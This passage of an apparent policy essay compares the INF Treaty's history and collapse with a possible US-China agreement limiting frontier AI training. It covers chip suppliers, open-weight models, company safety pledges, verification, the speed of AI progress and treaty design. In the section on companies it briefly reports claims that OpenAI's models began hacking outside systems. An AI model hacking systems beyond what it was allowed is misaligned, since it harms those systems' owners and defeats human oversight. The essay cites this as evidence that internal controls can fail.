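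Ukraine reported in October 2025 that Russia had fired the 9M729 missile at it 23 times since August, at targets more than 1,200 kilometres away. If the report is right, there is no longer serious doubt about the missile's range, which diplomats had disputed since 2013.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Countries outside the agreement

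China never joined the INF Treaty. In a column for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz estimated that about 95 per cent of China's missiles would have violated it. Putin complained that nearly all of Russia's neighbours were developing weapons of the kind the treaty banned, and Trump called it "unacceptable" for the United States to keep to the agreement if Russia and China did not. In 2007 Russia had drafted a United Nations proposal for every country with such missiles to join the treaty. The United States supported the proposal, but it failed.

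How much China contributed to the American withdrawal is unclear. Washington spent years trying to bring Russia back into compliance and said it would stop its own missile research if Russia complied, which suggests that Russia's violation mattered most. But the US Army has since taken Typhon to the Philippines and Australia, and a new hypersonic missile to Australia. According to Xinhua's *Germany to buy Tomahawk cruise missiles from U.S* (2026), Germany is buying its own Tomahawks because the Trump administration scrapped a plan to station American ones there. If Washington and Moscow ever negotiated again, those missiles would pose the same problem as the Pershing IAs did in 1987, because they would belong to a third country.

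China, which was not a party to the INF Treaty, gradually weakened it by building missiles that the treaty banned its two parties from having. An AI agreement would depend on other countries from the start. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and the few other suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment did not admit inspectors, new chips could reach either party without being counted. Countries that host large data centres would also have to take part. Companies can rent computing power abroad, as Chinese developers already do, so a ban that applied only on American and Chinese soil would move the largest training runs to other countries.

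Downloadable models are a different problem, because no list of member states would cover everyone who has them. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models for anyone to copy and modify. An agreement could stop them from publishing new models but could not recall the old ones. MIRI's draft would ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further, yet it leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Running at full speed, 16 of these chips would reach that limit in about ten weeks. Small teams in many countries could therefore do forbidden training on a downloaded model without owning enough chips to have to declare them.

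At the start, the United States and China would need only the chip suppliers and the main hosts of data centres to sign, and these countries are few enough to bargain with individually. The two would also need to agree not to release models that would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

### Companies that own the models

An AI agreement would also need the cooperation of the companies that own frontier models. American companies made their clearest promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including any risk of cyberattacks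 or of help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later laws and that its signatories drew different conclusions from it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord does not limit how powerful a model may become. Nvidia signed, but the terms cover models, not the chips that inspectors would need to track.

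Such audits could still help an international agreement, because inspectors would find records and trained staff already in place. But a promise that a company can abandon at will gives China no assurance. Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, a company's own controls can fail even when its staff have noticed the danger.

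The US government also has stronger powers. Forlini (2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company to improve their security before they returned. The state can therefore still control privately owned AI. But these controls applied to finished models, and an agreement on training would need a law allowing officials to enter a company's data centres before a model was ready to sell.

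Companies could also strain an agreement after it took effect. Basu cites a leaked Anthropic prospectus that laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who had paid for growth would have a strong interest in loosening any limit on training, and they might need to persuade only the president. Trump left the INF Treaty without asking the Senate, which had approved it by 93 votes to 5.

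### Six years of talks and eight months of AI progress

The INF talks took six years, but the missiles changed so little in that time that an SS-20 built in 1981 would have fit the definitions in the 1987 treaty.

AI can change a great deal in a fraction of that time. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its tasks and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent in the standard version and 100 per cent with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The test covers one kind of reasoning and does not measure danger. But if negotiators had required special controls for any model scoring 50 per cent or more, a rule that applied to no frontier model in March would have covered one already on sale by the end of the year.

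The comparison with six years somewhat overstates how long diplomats need. Political disagreement took up most of that time, and work on the joint text lasted only from the spring of 1987 to December. Governments that both wanted an AI agreement might need about as many months to write one, which would still be roughly the time that ARC-AGI-3 scores took to rise.

The speed of AI development may make compliance disputes harder to manage than the negotiation itself. The United States took six years from its first suspicions about the 9M729 to make a public finding, and another five to leave the treaty. It could wait that long because the stakes were limited. The defence secretary, Jim Mattis, said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", although by October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable". In six years, an unchallenged AI project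 could produce several generations of models. Even the INF Treaty's six months' notice of withdrawal would be a long time, because a party could use it to prepare for a large training run and start the run on the day the limits ended.

### Failure, or three decades of benefit

Ford describes two ways American officials remember the treaty. In one, it failed because Russia signed, cheated and got away with it for years, while American compliance left the United States without missiles it could have used to deter Russia and, later, China. In the other, NATO's deployments gave Moscow a reason to bargain, and the bargain removed the SS-20s. Ford thinks both memories are useful, and he reminds his students that about 20 years of Russian compliance "isn't nothing".

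The record favours the second view, though more because the benefits came early than for Ford's reason. The two countries had destroyed the banned missiles within three years, and Russia's later cheating did not bring any of them back. By the US account, Russia first deployed the 9M729 in December 2016, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect. The disadvantage to the United States was real but fairly small while it still had plenty of missiles at sea and on aircraft, and it grew as China's arsenal did. Arbatov's claim that abandoning arms control agreements "always damages" a country's security is too sweeping, but Europe has not become safer from intermediate-range missiles since 2019.

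An AI agreement could not secure lasting benefits in the same way, because a pause in training destroys nothing. If it collapsed after ten years, companies would resume with better chips and whatever they had learned in the meantime. Any lasting gain would have to come from how people used the time. Researchers might, for instance, make enough progress on alignment to build the next models safely, which is the purpose of MIRI's proposed agreement. By that standard, an agreement might be a great success if it lasted as long as the INF Treaty, but three years could easily be too short.

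Ford also argues that building up first "fails well", because a country that gets no agreement at least has stronger defences. McGuire could make the same argument for a longer American lead. It would hold if the main danger were China, but a longer lead would not protect the United States from losing control of its own models.

### Designing an AI agreement to last

As the treaty was ending, Blair and Schwartz proposed several changes to help future arms agreements last longer. They were writing about missiles, but most of their suggestions have counterparts in proposals for AI.

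They would have set ceilings instead of banning a whole class of weapons. A ban is easier to verify, but a ceiling might have let Russia and the United States keep some missiles to counter third countries. They would also have restricted only nuclear missiles, not conventional ones. The equivalent for AI would be to control only the most dangerous models or uses, as Brundage's minimum standards would, but these are hard to separate from ordinary commercial work.

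MIRI's draft sets a ceiling on compute and provides for lowering it as training methods improve. Pressure to raise the ceiling could be harder to manage. If American companies found a profitable use for larger models, the United States would want a higher ceiling, China could veto it, and the United States might then leave the agreement.

Blair and Schwartz suggest a "Changing Circumstances Clause" for disagreements of this kind. Either party could demand a new negotiation, and the treaty would lapse if the parties failed to agree by a deadline. This might have forced Washington and Moscow to deal with China's missiles openly. In an AI agreement the clause would be dangerous, because circumstances change every few months and the country in the lead could invoke it and wait for the treaty to lapse. Keeping the old limits in force until both sides accepted new ones would be safer, although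 a country that liked the old limits would then have little reason to hurry.

Their case for inspections that last as long as the treaty is stronger. They argue that evidence from inspectors would have made Russia's denials much harder to sustain. But simply extending the INF rules would probably not have been enough, because they exempted elimination sites from short-notice visits. One of those sites was Kapustin Yar, the range where Russia says it tested the 9M729. Permanent inspections of AI would likewise need to reach new and undeclared sites.

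Blair and Schwartz also want more countries to join the talks from the start. That would slow the talks, which is a serious drawback in AI. As a compromise, the United States and China could settle the main limits and sign separate agreements with the chip suppliers, as Washington did in 1987 with the countries that hosted its missiles.

The INF Treaty gave an injured party few options between complaining to the commission and withdrawing. The United States had to improvise its research programme and sanctions nine years after it first suspected a violation. An AI agreement could list the responses in advance, starting with Brundage's suggestion of cutting off access to new chips. That penalty would hurt China far more than the United States, so Beijing would want some other penalty that American leaders feared. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to help cut off the chips, and they would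 want to see the evidence first. France and Germany took years to accept the American case against Russia, so an AI agreement would need proof that the accusing government could share.
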